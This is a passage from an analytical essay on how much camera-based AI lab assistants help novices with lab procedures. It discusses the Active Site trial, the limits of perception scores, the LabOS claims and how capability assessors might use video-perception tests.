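Rodriguez and colleagues also examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice and performed badly when given poor prompts. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these consequential mistakes. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes their conclusion that the models in the trial gave less help than a text-based model could have given in 2026.

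Better perception alone wouldn't have fixed this problem. A model could have watched a participant handle every tube perfectly and still approved the wrong fragments, because it had recommended them. If a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found a larger benefit, that might be simply because their written advice had improved, so it would not be evidence that they could see pipetting errors.

### When a perception score limits the benefit

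If a model can help only by detecting errors in the footage, its perception score sets an upper limit on how many errors people can correct with its help. In the example with four links, the model detects 42 of every 100 errors, so people could correct at most 42, even if its advice were always right and they always followed it. The limit holds only for errors, camera views and settings similar to those in the test. A score from staged errors that are easy to see would make the limit too high.

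Advice can also help when the model can't see the error. A model with no camera can remind every user to put on a fresh tip before touching the primers. If this prevents half of all tip reuse, that is better than the 27% correction rate in the example, even though the model would score no better than chance on a perception test. A worker can also describe a problem, such as cloudy medium, and get useful advice without the model seeing it.

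Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks in the Active Site trial into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the comparison group. This may be because the models helped people to choose an approach, understand a procedure or start sooner, none of which requires a model to detect a mistake in someone's technique.

Repeated attempts further weaken the link between perception and outcome. Participants in the trial could try each task as often as they liked in the available time. If a novice has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. Repetition can also give a model more chances to notice a habitual error. If the model has a 60% chance of catching the error each time, and its misses are independent, it has a 94% chance of catching it at least once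 in three attempts. The misses may not be independent, though, because the same bad camera angle might hide the error every time.

A high perception score doesn't guarantee that a model will help people at all. People may ignore a correct warning, misunderstand it or receive it too late. They may also make most of their serious mistakes before the camera is on, as many participants did when they chose the wrong fragments.

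A trial could test how much it helps for the model to see the work by giving two groups the same glasses, model and protocol, but sending the camera's frames to the model for only one group. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would come from the footage. Adding a third group without a model would show the total benefit. Setting up a PCR would be a suitable task because it is harmless and takes hours instead of weeks, and negative controls would reveal some of the contamination.

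Recording all three groups would also let experts count how many errors were visible, how many the model detected, how often its advice was right and how often people followed it. If the trial showed no benefit, these counts would help to explain why.

### LabOS's junior scientists

According to Scientific American, the makers of LabOS, a camera-based assistant, report that junior scientists with one week of LabOS training got results virtually indistinguishable from those of experts. The procedure increased the amount of a certain protein in cells. "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor," Le Cong, one of the project's leaders, told the magazine.

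Cong and colleagues' preprint reports more specifically that the junior scientists achieved more than 80% efficiency, based on the level of the protein in the target cells. Neither account gives the number of junior scientists or describes a control group, so the result doesn't show how much of their success was due to LabOS. A week of practice with a written protocol or an experienced colleague might have worked just as well.

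The missing sample size matters because a few successes can easily occur by chance. If half of all junior scientists would reach the expert level after a week of ordinary training, everyone in a group of two would reach it a quarter of the time, and everyone in a group of three one time in eight. It would also be useful to know whether Cong knew whose results were whose when comparing them. The assessors in the Active Site trial did not know whose results they were assessing.

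The result also doesn't separate the effect of error detection from that of instruction. LabOS first recorded experts and captured important details of how they worked, then guided the junior scientists through the procedure. Those details might have been enough to produce good results even if the system had never noticed a mistake. Junior scientists in a university laboratory may also have much more experience than Active Site's novices, so a comparison between the two studies would be weak evidence about the effect of cameras.

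### Use in capability assessments

Assessors of AI capabilities need evidence about several steps between a visible error and its correction, but many of their tests measure knowledge. For example, SecureBio's 2026 assessment of new OpenAI models includes question-and-answer tests on subjects from general biology to practical troubleshooting. A high score is evidence that the model can give good advice when someone describes a problem accurately, but not that it would notice the problem on video.

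A separate score for video perception would help fill this gap if it came with enough detail to interpret. Assessors would need the share of each type of mistake that the model caught, its false-alarm rate, and the scores of people and of the same model without video. They would also need the exact model version, frame rate, image size and prompt.

It would make sense to test each model with both an ordinary set-up and a stronger one. The ordinary set-up, with default settings and a simple prompt, would approximate what a novice is likely to get. The stronger one, with more frames, close crops and a detailed checklist, would better indicate what a skilled developer could build. Hong and colleagues warn that their trial may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, partly because later systems may have better tools and interfaces. Their participants had only four hours of training in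 using the models.

Trials with people do not necessarily cost more than benchmarks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. However, the trial required four people's dedicated work for more than a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial with two groups of 300 people would cost about $7.5 million.

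Speed is a bigger advantage of perception tests. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and the reanalysis followed nine months later. Once a team has filmed and labelled its clips, it can test each new model on them soon after the model is released. Assessors could use the scores to decide when a new trial is worth running, for example when a model first detects most tip reuse in unfamiliar laboratories without raising many false alarms.
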